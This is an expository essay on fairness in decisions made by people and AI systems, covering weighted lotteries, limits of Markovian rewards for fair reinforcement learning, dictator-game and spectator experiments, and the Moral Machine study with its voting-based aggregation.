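If Ann would benefit from the kidney slightly more than Ben, maximizing the sum of benefits always gives it to her. Broome thought this unfair to Ben, whose claim is nearly as strong. In *Fair Bias*, Segal (2004) quotes Broome's proposal "to give each person a chance proportional to his claim" and works out what follows if the proportion is exact, though Broome did not mean it to be.

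Suppose the good is worth 30 to one person and 15 to another. If their chances are proportional to these benefits, they are 2/3 and 1/3, and the expected utilities are 20 and 5. The total of 25 falls between the 30 from always choosing the first person and the 22.5 from a fair coin. Segal proves that only one social welfare function always makes the chances proportional to the benefits, the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities. The Nash product leads to a fair coin however much the benefits differ, because doubling what one person would gain doubles the product for every lottery.

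Weighted lotteries can lead to more deaths. In another of Segal's examples, a single dose of medicine would save one patient with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/4. A lottery that gives them the dose with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 leaves them with survival chances of 1/3 and 1/12, or 5/12 in total. Always treating the first patient would give 1/2, so the lottery causes, on average, one extra death in every twelve such cases. Broome himself did not favor lotteries in every case. When rescuers can save either five people or one, he would save the five, whereas the philosopher Frances Kamm suggested a lottery that gives the five a chance of 5/6.

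*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, applies Broome's view to AI systems and concludes that they need some randomness. One reason it gives is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same or similar systems. If fifty employers use the same ranking, an applicant who narrowly misses the cut-off at one will miss it at all of them, whereas separate lotteries would give her some chance at each.

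### Do people judge equivalent lotteries equally fair?

Two procedures can give everyone the same chances, and one can still seem fairer than the other. In *On the Fairness of Random Procedures*, Eliaz and Rubinstein presented six pairs of essentially equivalent procedures to 677 students from 58 countries. The table gives the answers to four of the pairs as percentages.

| Procedure A | Procedure B | A is fairer | B is fairer | Equally fair |
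|---|---|---|---|---|
| A committee chair counts the votes on firing an employee in private, then shows them to him | The chair opens the votes in front of the employee in random order, so one member's vote appears to decide | 56 | 18 | 26 |
| A randomly chosen student picks the exam date | Every student writes down a date, and someone draws one note | 5 | 52 | 43 |
| A doctor tosses a coin to decide which twin gets their mother's kidney | The mother tosses the coin | 31 | 10 | 58 |
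| The candidate whose name comes out of the draw gets the job | The candidate whose name stays in gets the job | 14 | 2 | 84 |

The share of students who judged a pair equally fair ranged from 26 to 84 per cent. All had taken or were taking a game theory course, so they may have been more likely than most people to notice that the procedures were equivalent. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that people value taking part in a procedure and want to spare the person tossing the coin the burden of deciding. In the kidney question, Eliaz and Rubinstein asked about fairness from the mother's point of view.

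The survey complicates the ex ante view. If fairness depended only on each person's chances, everyone who understood the questions should have called all six pairs equally fair. The survey doesn't test Diamond's claim, though, because both procedures in every pair are random.

### What a reward model makes of a coin toss

Ordinary reward learning builds in Harsanyi's second premise. Training raises the expected score from the reward model, so the system ranks its options as an expected-utility maximizer would. Suppose labellers compare "Ann gets the kidney" with "Ben gets the kidney" and split evenly. The reward model gives both outcomes the same score. A coin toss between them has the same expected score, so training gives the system no reason to prefer the toss to simply choosing Ann or Ben.

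Small errors in the fitted scores then matter a great deal. If Ann's score is 1.01 and Ben's is 1.00, a toss scores 1.005, and a system that maximizes its score picks Ann every time. RLHF penalizes departures from the earlier model's answers, which preserves some randomness, but not necessarily the right amount. If the scores were equal, a model that picked Ann nine times in ten before training would still do so afterward.

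With Broome's redescription, labellers could compare "Ann gets the kidney after winning a fair toss" with "Ann gets the kidney because the system picked her", and the reward model could learn to score the toss higher. This works only if the toss appears in the record, for instance because the system calls an outside random-number generator and logs the result. If the system randomizes internally, a fair lottery and a biased choice both produce the record "Ann gets the kidney", so they get the same score.

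### Taking turns

When a good is available repeatedly, people can take turns, and the fair choice today depends on who got it before. Suppose Ann and Ben share a parking space for just two days, Monday and Tuesday, and a system assigns it each morning. Whoever goes without the space on Monday should get it on Tuesday.

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and the action the system takes. The space is empty on Tuesday morning no matter who used it on Monday, so Tuesday's reward cannot depend on who that was. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for giving the space to Ann or Ben on Monday, and let $a_2$ and $b_2$ be the corresponding rewards for Tuesday.

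| Monday | Tuesday | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | $a_1 + a_2$ |
| Ben | Ben | $b_1 + b_2$ |
| Ann | Ben | $a_1 + b_2$ |
| Ben | Ann | $b_1 + a_2$ |

Each way of taking turns should have a higher total than either way of giving one person both days. But the two totals for taking turns add up to $a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2$, and so do the two totals for giving one person both days. Whatever numbers the developer picks, the totals for taking turns therefore cannot both be larger than the other two.

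A developer could make "Ann on Monday, Ben on Tuesday" the best plan by setting $a_1$ and $b_2$ high. But if Ben takes the space on Monday by mistake, the best plan under that reward is still to give it to him again on Tuesday.

The problem can be fixed by adding to the state a tally of how many days each person has had the space, and making the reward the increase in the lower of the two counts. If Ann parked on Monday, the tally is (1, 0). Giving Ben the space on Tuesday raises the lower count from 0 to 1 and earns 1, while giving it to Ann again earns 0. If Ben parked on Monday, these rewards are reversed. Taking turns in either order now earns 1 in total, and giving one person both days earns 0.

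Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this repair in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. Their welfare function gives the most weight to whoever has least, so who should receive the next unit depends on what each person has accumulated. If two people have 10 and 2, it should go to the second. Once the state includes these totals, the system can receive the change in welfare after each action as an ordinary reward, and the changes add up to the welfare of the final totals.

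### What memory can and cannot repair

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how general the problem is. A Markovian reward can make almost any single policy (a rule for what a system does in each state) the best one, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the present state. But training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that when a ranking of all policies depends on several people's expected total rewards, one Markovian reward can reproduce it only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the individual rewards. They describe this result as an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem.

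Therefore, no Markovian reward can express maximin over expected totals, unless the same person is worst off under every policy. The same is true of maximizing one person's total while keeping another's at or above a floor, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the floor.

A tally does not remove this limit. The reward can now depend on what each person has actually received, but the system still maximizes an average over possible histories. In the parking example, it maximizes the expected minimum. Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to the enlarged states too, so the reward still cannot express the goal of maximizing the minimum of expected utilities, and therefore cannot capture the case for tossing a coin over a single kidney.

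Siddique and colleagues set out to maximize the welfare of people's expected totals, but their theorem covers the expected welfare of the actual totals. Suppose welfare is a weighted sum, with a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off person's utility and 1/3 on the better-off person's. Tossing a coin for the kidney gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the welfare of the expected utilities is 0.5. But both possible results have a welfare of 1/3, so the expected welfare is 1/3, the same as for picking Ann. The two measures are equal when chance plays no part in the results.

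Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, also score a policy by its average over histories, but they examine when within a history to assess fairness. In one example, two countries each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, then country B gets the same for the next two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. The plans are equally fair if judged only by the final totals. But adding up the lower of the two countries' running totals at the end of each month gives the first plan a score of 60,000 and the second 100,000.

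They also prove that a finite memory can replace the full history exactly when the measure of how each person is doing takes a limited number of values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track it. A count over a hundred days meets these conditions, but an unlimited count does not.

Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that baked one doughnut at each of 100 steps for five customers, who were not always at the counter. Their algorithm kept a tally of the doughnuts each customer had received, and learned more from each decision by calculating the reward it would have produced under other tallies. It accumulated more Nash welfare than a version that kept the tally but didn't make these calculations, and more than a neural network that had to learn what to remember.

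Siddique and colleagues add fairness after training. They leave the trained policy unchanged and add a second network, which takes the state and the tally as input and shifts the policy's choices towards actions that raise welfare. In a simulation of two endangered species, this protected the smaller population better than the other methods did. It worked less well in a simulated farm with four crops. An unmodified agent earned about 700 in total, almost all from one crop. Adding the second network raised the total to 804, but only 0.03 of that came from the least-harvested crop. An agent that used the same learning algorithm but trained for fairness from the start earned 483 in total, with 52 from its least-harvested crop.

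### What raters need to compare

Raters who compare only single outcomes cannot teach a system to take turns or toss coins. If Ann and Ben need the same kidney, raters can say that giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, and a reward model can learn this perfectly, but their answers contain no information about how to choose between the two.

Raters who compare histories can teach a system to take turns. They can mark "Ann, then Ben" as better than "Ann, then Ann", and a reward model that reads the whole history or a suitable tally can fit their answers. The vaccine example shows that raters need to see the order of events as well as the final totals. Raters can also use histories to teach a system to toss coins, as long as the histories record the toss and the raters can tell it was fair.

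If the system randomizes internally, raters have to compare whole policies. They can learn almost nothing from a single case, since a fair lottery and a biased choice can both end with Ann getting the kidney. They need to know each person's chances or see many similar cases. A fair coin would favour Ann in all of ten cases only about once in a thousand sets of ten. Developers then have to train on a score for the whole policy, and an ordinary reward for each outcome or history cannot always reproduce that score. Skalse and Abate sketch a method that estimates each person's expected total reward separately and adjusts the policy to raise a chosen function of those totals.

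Even a full statement of everyone's chances might leave out something raters care about. Nearly three quarters of Eliaz and Rubinstein's students saw a difference in fairness between two ways of opening the same envelopes, so a policy description may also need to include who carries out the draw and who is watching.

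## Dictator games and impartial spectators

Respondents to the fruit survey said what they thought was just, but they gave up nothing by saying so. To see whether people will pay for fairness, economists use the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. The players are usually anonymous to each other, so the dictator has nothing to gain from being generous. A selfish dictator keeps everything. If dictators give money away in a regular pattern, a system that infers preferences from behaviour could learn something about fairness from their choices.

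### Do dictators choose consistently?

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students play the dictator game at varying prices of giving. Each student divided tokens between herself and an anonymous partner in eight problems, or eleven in the last session. In one problem she had 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if she kept them and 2 points each if she passed them on. In another, the values were reversed. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

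Varying the value of kept and passed tokens reveals inconsistent choices. Suppose a student takes 50 points and gives her partner 20 when passing a token doubles its value, but takes 20 and gives 50 when keeping a token doubles its value. In the first problem, she could have taken 30 and given 60, which is more for both than the 20 and 50 she chose in the second. In the second, she could have taken 60 and given 30, which is more for both than the 50 and 20 she chose in the first. Her choices imply that she prefers each division to the other, so no utility function that rises with both players' payoffs can explain them. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the title, rules out contradictions like this one, including longer cycles. If a person's choices satisfy it, some well-behaved utility function fits them all.

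Eighteen students violated at least one of the three consistency axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, but only three did so by more than a small margin. In a simulation of the eight-problem version, 78 per cent of subjects who chose at random violated the axioms, so the test was not easy to pass by chance.

Many students followed a simple rule. The table shows how a student following each of three rules would divide the 60 tokens that double in value when passed. It also gives the percentage of students who followed each rule exactly, and the percentage whose choices came closest to it, including those who followed it exactly.

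| Rule | Points for self | Points for partner | Exact (%) | Closest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 60 | 0 | 23 | 47 |
| Equalize | 40 | 40 | 14 | 30 |
| Maximize the total | 0 | 120 | 6 | 22 |

On average, the students passed 19.4 of these 60 tokens, which left them with about 41 points and their partners with 39. This is almost an equal split, but only one student in seven consistently equalized payoffs. The average combines students who kept everything with students who gave a lot, so a single utility function fitted to it would describe few of them.

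### Measuring aversion to inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function in 1999 that is now a standard way to describe such choices. For two people, it is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's own money and $x_j$ is the other person's. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how much she dislikes being behind, and $\beta_i$ how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that $\beta_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so that nobody would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead.

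Two choices are enough to estimate Ann's $\beta$. First, she can have $10 while Ben gets nothing, or they can have $5 each. She chooses $5 each. The unequal option is worth $10 - 10\beta$ to her and the equal one is worth 5, so $\beta$ must be above 0.5. Next, she can have $10 while Ben gets nothing, or they can have $4 each. She takes the $10. Now $10 - 10\beta$ must exceed 4, so $\beta$ is below 0.6. The estimate also predicts choices she hasn't made. An option that gives her $12 and Ben $4 would be worth $12 - 8\beta$ to her, which is more than 7.2, so she should prefer it to $7 each.

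The estimate depends on the assumed formula. As long as Ann is ahead, her utility equals $(1-\beta)x_i + \beta x_j$, which is also the utility of someone who is indifferent to inequality but gives Ben's money a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ relative to her own. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting Ann choose between $5 each and $5 for herself with $9 for Ben. Someone who only wants Ben to have more would take the second option, while someone who dislikes being behind would take the first. Under either explanation, Ann's utility already includes Ben's money, so adding her utility to his would count his money twice.

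Andreoni and Miller ran a test of this kind with the 34 students in their last session. In one problem, the student held 10 tokens, her partner held 130, and she chose how much every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At 10 cents, she would get $1 and her partner $13. A lower value would cost them both money but narrow the gap. Across five such problems, eight students set a value below 10 cents at least once, mostly when they would get less than their partner. In the problem above, the Fehr-Schmidt function predicts a value of zero for anyone whose $\alpha$ is above 1/12 and 10 cents for anyone whose $\alpha$ is below it. The seven students who reduced the value there moved in the direction the function predicts for a high $\alpha$, but they chose 5 cents on average, and only one student went to zero in any of the five problems.

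### Which fairness rankings fit into one score

A reward model isn't limited to this formula. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that a utility function can represent any ranking of distributions that is complete, transitive and continuous. A complete ranking compares every pair of distributions. In a transitive ranking, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity means that if A is strictly better than B, A remains better after any small enough change to either.

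When a ranking also counts it as an improvement for everyone to have more, a distribution's score can be the amount each person gets in the equal distribution that is exactly as good. Under maximin, giving three people 14, 9 and 1 is as good as giving them 1 each, so it scores 1. It scores 8 under the sum and about 5 under the Nash product. Continuity guarantees that a matching equal distribution exists, because as everyone's equal amount rises, the ranking cannot jump from "worse" to "better" without passing through "equally good".

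A reward model can therefore learn maximin from comparisons of distributions if it has enough data and a flexible enough form. But these comparisons only determine how to rank outcomes that involve no risk. Scoring outcomes by the lowest utility or by its square root produces the same ranking of those outcomes, but can produce different rankings of gambles. The problem with tossing a coin for a single kidney also remains.

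Leximin is a stricter version of maximin that also compares the worst-off people first, but if they are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. Suppose Ann has 1 unit and Ben has 9. Leximin ranks this above any equal distribution of 1 unit or less each, because Ann has at least as much and Ben has more. But it ranks any equal distribution of more than 1 unit each, even 1.001, above the original, because the worst-off person then has more. No equal distribution is therefore exactly as good as the original, so the construction fails.

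No other construction works either, as long as amounts can vary continuously:

1. For any amount $t$, leximin ranks $(t, t+1)$ above $(t, t)$, so the first must have a higher score. This leaves an interval between the two scores.
2. For any larger amount $s$, leximin ranks $(s, s)$ above $(t, t+1)$. The interval for $s$ therefore lies entirely above the interval for $t$.
3. Every amount then has its own interval, and none of them overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as amounts.
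4. There are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

Rounding to whole dollars avoids the problem. If two people each receive between $0 and $99, multiplying the lower amount by 100 and adding the higher one reproduces leximin exactly. Giving Ann $1 and Ben $9 scores 109, while giving them $2 each scores 202. However, a dollar for the worse-off person then counts 100 times as much as a dollar for the other, and with three people the largest weight is 10,000. A reward model learns such weights poorly from ordinary comparisons, because once it scores two options 4 points apart, it predicts the choice with 98 per cent confidence, and further training does little to widen the gap. Raters would have to judge many pairs in which one option gives the worst-off person one more dollar and the other gives somebody else an enormous gain.

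### What dictators prefer not to know

These results show that a score can represent many views of fairness, but they don't show that a dictator's choices reveal which one she holds. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether generous dictators care about what the other player receives. Their dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In the baseline version, everyone knew that the other player would get $1 under A and $5 under B, so the fair choice cost the dictator $1.

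In another version, dictators saw only their own payoffs. The other player's payoffs were either the same as in the baseline or reversed, in which case A was better for both players. A dictator could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost.

Forty-four per cent did not click, and dictators in this version were significantly less generous than those in the baseline. This is hard to explain if generous dictators care only about final payoffs. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a dictator picks the fair option in the baseline when $\beta$ is above 0.2. She should also want to click, because what she learns determines which option she prefers, and she could ignore it if she didn't like it. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people choose fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

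Later experiments mostly support the finding. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) report that 45 per cent of the 3,332 participants in 14 studies of this game avoided the information. The share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and other experiments, including some with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which suggests that worry about the experimenter's opinion does not fully explain it.

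Grossman and Hua note that inattention could account for a sizable part of the ignorance, and that the design of the screen affects how many people stay ignorant. Far fewer did when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the game revealed the payoffs unless they opted out.

A developer who estimated $\beta$ from the baseline would therefore get a higher figure than one who used the version with the button, even if the two groups of dictators held the same values. Choices in both versions reflect concern for the other player, self-interest and concern for one's image. The baseline choices may overstate how much people care about fair outcomes, but training on choices from the version with the button could teach a system to avoid finding out whom its actions harm.

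### Removing the stake

One way to reduce the mixture of self-interest and fairness in these choices is to have people divide money between two others. Another is to have them choose before they know which share will be theirs, but their attitude to risk then affects the choice.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, recruited about 1,000 spectators in the United States and about 1,000 in Norway. Each spectator decided the pay of two real workers who had completed the same task online. One worker had provisionally earned $6 and the other nothing. The spectator could leave the money as it was or move any whole number of dollars between them. The spectators didn't know the workers' nationalities, and the workers never learned who had earned the $6.

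The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker got the money. In the second, the more productive worker had earned it. The third again used a lottery, but giving the poorer worker $1 cost the richer one $2, so an equal split left only $2 each. The table shows the percentage of spectators who divided the money equally.

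| Source of the inequality | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 54 | 78 |
| Productivity | 15 | 36 |
| Luck, with costly redistribution | 58 | 76 |

Almås and colleagues measured the remaining inequality as the gap between the workers' incomes divided by their total, which is 0 for an equal split and 1 if one worker gets everything. Americans left an average inequality of about 0.36 when luck determined the earnings and 0.56 when productivity did. The Norwegian averages, calculated from the reported overall mean and treatment effects, were roughly 0.17 and 0.32. Merit made a large difference in both countries, but Norwegians accepted less inequality from merit than Americans accepted from luck.

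The cost of redistribution made almost no difference to spectators' choices. Most spectators in both countries were willing to lose a third of the money to pay the workers equally, whereas 22 per cent of Andreoni and Miller's dictators came closest to maximizing the total. Almås and colleagues suggest that experimental design may explain why studies have reached different results about how much people value efficiency. Their spectators each made one decision with none of their own money at stake, while in most earlier studies people made several decisions about their own money.

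As with needs and tastes in the fruit survey, a reward model given only the final incomes could not fit both the choices people made when the money came from luck and those they made when it came from merit. Its input would also have to include the source of the money.

### Spectators who disagree

Almås and colleagues sort the spectators' views into three main types. Egalitarians think the workers should get equal pay in either case. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck. Libertarians, in the study's sense of the term, accept both.

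| Fairness view | United States (%) | Norway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15 | 36 |
| Meritocratic | 38 | 43 |
| Libertarian | 29 | 14 |
| Other | 18 | 8 |

These are estimates for whole populations, because each spectator decided only once and an equal split after a lottery could come from an egalitarian or a meritocrat. The researchers calculated the share of meritocrats by subtracting the percentage of people who gave more to the lottery winner from the percentage who gave more to the productive worker. To learn one person's view, a developer would have to ask her about both cases. The libertarian figure has a further weakness, because leaving the $6 with the lottery winner is also the easiest choice for a spectator who doesn't care.

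The two countries differ more than the political groups within them. Averaged over the three situations, inequality was 0.43 in the American sample and 0.24 in the Norwegian one, a difference of 0.19. Conservatives and non-conservatives differed by 0.11 in the United States and 0.13 in Norway.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Worldwide, the source of an inequality again had a much larger effect than the cost of redistribution on whether people accepted it. People in different countries disagreed mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Meritocratic views were most common in the West. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study's publication in September 2026, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. *Attitudes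 to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in richer countries, and richer people within countries, are more meritocratic.

Outside an experiment, spectators also have to judge what caused an inequality. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2022), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, found that most meritocrats moved towards an equal split when they were unsure whether performance or luck was responsible. A system given only their decisions could wrongly classify them as egalitarians. Telling every spectator the cause removes this confusion, but their answers then apply only where the system can also establish the cause.

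A developer who trains on spectators' choices doesn't have to separate a person's sense of fairness from her wish to keep the money. But those choices don't show how much a spectator would give up for the division she prefers, and the developer still has to decide which spectators to ask. Most spectators in the United States and Norway would teach a system to divide a lottery prize equally. If the views reported from China and India carried over to the same task, most spectators there would teach it to leave the prize with the winner. Collecting more answers from any of these countries would measure the views there more precisely, but it wouldn't settle which view the system should adopt.

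## Whom a self-driving car should spare, and who should get a kidney

Spectators who divide money between strangers have no stake in the result. From 2016, a website called the Moral Machine asked its users for similar judgements about lives, by having them choose which strangers a driverless car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million answers from 233 countries and territories. These answers are stated preferences about how to treat other people, and they provide a favourable test of whether such preferences can encode impartiality.

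### The Moral Machine

Each dilemma shows a car whose brakes have failed. The car kills one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The user clicks on the outcome she prefers. Each group has one to five characters from a set of twenty, which includes a girl, an elderly man, an executive, a homeless person and a dog.

A session has 13 dilemmas, one of which is entirely random. The other 12 test six contrasts twice each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large people, and high against low social status. The site also randomizes which group the car is heading for, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

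The researchers measured each preference as the probability that users spared characters with some feature minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite one. For age the difference was 0.49, which means users spared the younger group about three times in four, because these dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Users also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. The preference for the car staying on course was 0.06.

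The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Users in a cluster of Latin American and some French-influenced countries had an especially strong preference for sparing women and fit characters. Awad and colleagues also found that users in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Users chose to visit the site, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population. In the paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues add that they do not endorse valuing some people above others or think that cars should do so.

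### From 1.3 million voters to one choice

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used about 18 million of these comparisons from 1.3 million users to build a system that chooses in new dilemmas. It works in three steps.

1. **Model each voter.** The system describes an outcome $x$ with 23 numbers, most of which count how many characters of each type it involves. Each voter has a weight for every number, and the outcome's score is the weighted sum $\beta \cdot x$. The probability that the voter prefers $x$ to another outcome $z$ is $\Phi(\beta \cdot (x - z))$. The function $\Phi$, from the normal distribution, turns a score gap of 0 into 50 per cent and a gap of 1 into 84 per cent. Training finds the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.
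2. **Average the models.** The system adds up all the voters' weights and divides by the number of voters, because a car with a split second to react could not consult 1.3 million models.
3. **Vote on the new dilemma.** The averaged model gives a probability for every ranking of the available outcomes. The system treats these probabilities as shares of the electorate and applies a voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest average score. The car therefore only has to compute each outcome's average score and pick the highest.

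Averaging voters' scores can give a different result from a vote. Suppose two voters score outcome A above outcome B by 1 point, and a third scores B above A by 2.5. The first two each choose A 84 per cent of the time and the third almost never does, so the average probability of choosing A is about 56 per cent. But B's average score is 0.17 points higher, so the system picks B. In 3,000 test dilemmas built from the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

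This test shows that averaging loses little, but it doesn't show that the individual models are right. Each voter had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with ten features instead of 23, the learned models picked the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time when each voter answered 30 questions, and 92.4 per cent when each answered 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, but expect much of the error to cancel out across voters.

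The system is impartial between voters, since the formula gives each the same influence on the average. It is not impartial between the people on the road, because executives and homeless people have separate weights, and if voters on average favour executives, the car will too. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had described the original experiment's purpose as purely descriptive, although he and two of his co-authors also helped to propose the voting system. A record of whom people spare in a game is useful for psychology even if a car should not copy those choices.

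### The German rule against personal distinctions

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government published rules for automated driving. As Awad and colleagues summarize them, Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the Moral Machine results. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. A car that copied the average Moral Machine user would break this rule. Germany added a similar ban to its road traffic law in 2021. Noothigattu and colleagues intend their system only for cases that legal constraints leave undecided, so under such a law it could not use its weights for age, sex or status.

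The name-swapping test for impartiality doesn't settle who is right. Suppose a car spares Ann because she is an executive and Ben is homeless. If Ben were the executive and Ann were homeless, the car would spare Ben. It gives no weight to names, so it passes the test even though it treats homeless people as less important. Ruling this out requires specifying which features must not count, as Rule 9 does.

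Age is the hardest feature to justify ignoring in an impartial rule. Everyone who grows old was once young, so a rule that favours the young can protect each person equally over a whole life, while a rule that favours women gives most men no such protection at any age. A child who dies also usually loses more years than an elderly person does. Someone could therefore consider the users' preference for the young impartial and their preference for executives a prejudice. Awad and colleagues warn of a backlash when a driverless car first sacrifices a child, though they do not say that governments must follow public opinion on this.

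### Adding an option to treat people equally

Moral Machine users had to choose which group to save and could not say that the car should ignore sex or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this restriction affected the results. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and asked about one feature at a time. Roughly half of the respondents had to say which group a car should save. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

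When people had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7 per cent saved women over men. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. The main exception was that most people still wanted the car to save the larger number of lives.

A reward model trained on the forced answers would badly misrepresent the respondents' views. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a split of 87.7 to 12.3 gives saving women a reward about 2 points higher than saving men, since $\ln(87.7/12.3) \approx 1.96$, which looks like a strong preference. Yet the respondents came from the same population as those who almost unanimously wanted cars to ignore sex. The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks a car should ignore sex can still choose to save the woman when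 forced to decide with no other information. If most people use the same tie-breaker, a model will learn it as a strong preference, however little they care about it.

People can express the wish to ignore sex by comparing whole policies. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The other also considered age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent. A reward model trained on this comparison would score the impartial car about 2.2 points higher. As with tossing a coin, raters could express the fair view only when the options specified how to decide as well as the result.

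### The Moral Machine team's reply

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers argue that users were free to ignore any feature. Someone who thought age shouldn't matter could have decided every dilemma on other grounds, for instance by always letting the car stay on course. If millions of people had done this, the data would have shown no preference about age. The argument has some force, but it assumes that people who want a car to ignore age will also ignore it themselves when looking at a picture of a child.

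They also object to the wording of the survey. The first two answers said whom the car should kill, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection in a further study of 843 people, where the third answer said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore sex. 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

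The reply also reports unpublished data from the site. After their 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with a slider for each feature and state how much it should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own choices. In total, 585,531 users moved at least one slider, more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page. The table compares the three methods.

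| Feature | Choices in dilemmas | Most common view on sliders | Chose equality when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strong preference for the young | Favour the young | About 80% (first survey) |
| Sex | Weak preference for women | Treat equally | 92.6% (reworded survey) |
| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | Treat equally | 88.8% (reworded survey) |
| Status | Preference for high status | Treat equally | 84.7% (reworded survey) |

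Each method has a bias. The sliders started from the users' earlier choices, which may have discouraged people from moving them to the middle, and the first survey's wording made equality attractive. The methods still agree on sex, fitness and status, which is fairly strong evidence that people want cars to ignore these features. The researchers themselves accept that the dilemmas about status may have revealed a bias that users would not want a car to act on. Age remains in dispute, and a developer could get either answer depending on the method.

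### Preferences about what others should get

Dworkin, the legal philosopher who discussed expensive tastes, argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that some preferences should not count at all. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose that Ann and Ben each want a kidney equally. Carl is healthy but admires Ann's profession, so he wants her to have it. If each preference has a strength of 1, the totals are:

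- **Personal preferences only:** Ann 1, Ben 1.
- **External preferences included:** Ann 1 + 1 = 2, Ben 1.

Carl gains nothing he needs, but his preference breaks the tie. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because Ann's interest in the kidney counts once through her own preference and again through Carl's. He thought it undermined the main attraction of adding up preferences, which is that everyone counts equally. Ben's chance of a kidney now depends on how much other people respect or like him. If Carl preferred Ann because of her race, the calculation would be the same.

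The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nothing is counted twice. Carl's one preference counts once, like everyone else's, so leaving it out would mean failing to count Carl. The disagreement partly depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure how well people's lives go, it is hard to see why Carl's preference should add a point for a kidney he doesn't receive. If they are votes on who ought to get the kidney, Carl is entitled to one.

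The Moral Machine's users were closer to voters, since none of them was in front of the car. Hart's reply therefore works better for the voting-based system than it would for one that adds up welfare. But Dworkin's worry about equality still applies. A homeless pedestrian's chance of survival would depend on how strangers value homeless people, even though every stranger gets one vote.

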